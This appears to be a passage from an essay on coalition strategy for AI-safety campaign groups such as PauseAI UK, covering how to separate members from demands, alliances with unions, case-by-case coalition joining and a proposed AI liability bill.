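Much of the disagreement goes away if campaigners treat the choice of members and the choice of demands as separate decisions. The evidence that varied support helps a bill is about members, so it gives no reason to add demands. The fears about drift and a muddled message are mostly about demands. A campaign with varied members and one demand could in principle satisfy both sides, as the landmine and climate campaigns did.

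The two choices still affect each other. Each new member wants its own concern in the text, and a coalition that wants to grow is tempted to agree, which helps explain why the Declaration has 33 principles. The landmine campaign resisted this temptation by asking organisations to endorse the ban as it stood. That works only if enough organisations already care about the subject. For example, a union may decline to endorse a text on superintelligence that doesn't mention jobs.

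Partners can support each other's campaigns while keeping them separate. An AI group could send volunteers to help a union win limits on software that dismisses workers, and the union could later endorse a bill on frontier models. Each proposal would stay short, and neither partner would have to pretend that the two issues were the same. This arrangement depends on trust, because one side has to help first.

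A single organisation with many demands, such as Encode, can be a useful go-between but otherwise has fewer advantages. Voters find it harder to say in one sentence what such a group wants, and the group has more trouble knowing when to move from one issue to another.

### Joining coalitions case by case

Many focused groups already keep their own name and demand but join a coalition when a particular campaign suits them. PauseAI UK did this with the London march. PauseAI and ControlAI both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration but not the September letter to the Senate.

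PauseAI has also tried running its own campaign for partners to join. The campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with the fear of unemployment and moves on to catastrophe. According to da Rui and Fournes, the French chapter brought in six partner organisations and collected testimonies from more than seventy people, and an estimated 1,000 or more emails went to decision-makers. The chapter kept control of the message, which it might have lost in a coalition someone else had founded, but it had to do most of the work.

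This approach lets a group refuse coalitions whose demands would not reduce the danger it cares about, and leave when a campaign ends. But a group that appears only when it wants something will be owed few favours. The California research suggests that legislators respond best to partners who often work together, and one-off alliances do not build such a record. A group that joins late may also find that others have already written the text.

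The group's separate identity may also be clearer to its members than to outsiders. One reader told da Rui and Fournes that what PauseAI and PauseAI US do reflects on each other, however often they explain that they are separate organisations. If disclaimers do not work for those two, they are unlikely to work for PauseAI and a partner whose banner appears beside its own in a newspaper photograph.

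Deciding case by case also takes time. Someone has to read each invitation, check the partners, argue over the wording and explain the decision to members who dislike it. A group with twenty active volunteers could spend much of its year on this. It can save effort by listing in advance the demands it will support and the partners it will not work with, and by working with the same two or three allies whenever it can.

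PauseAI UK's proposed AI liability bill would be a good occasion to start building a broad coalition. Consumer groups, parents and unions all have reasons to want companies to pay for the harm their systems do, and the bill is a single request that MPs can accept or reject. PauseAI UK says it supports such laws partly because they would increase its influence, so it should tell its partners early that it sees the bill as a step towards a pause. Some may decline to join, but those that do join will be less likely to feel used when PauseAI UK asks for the pause.
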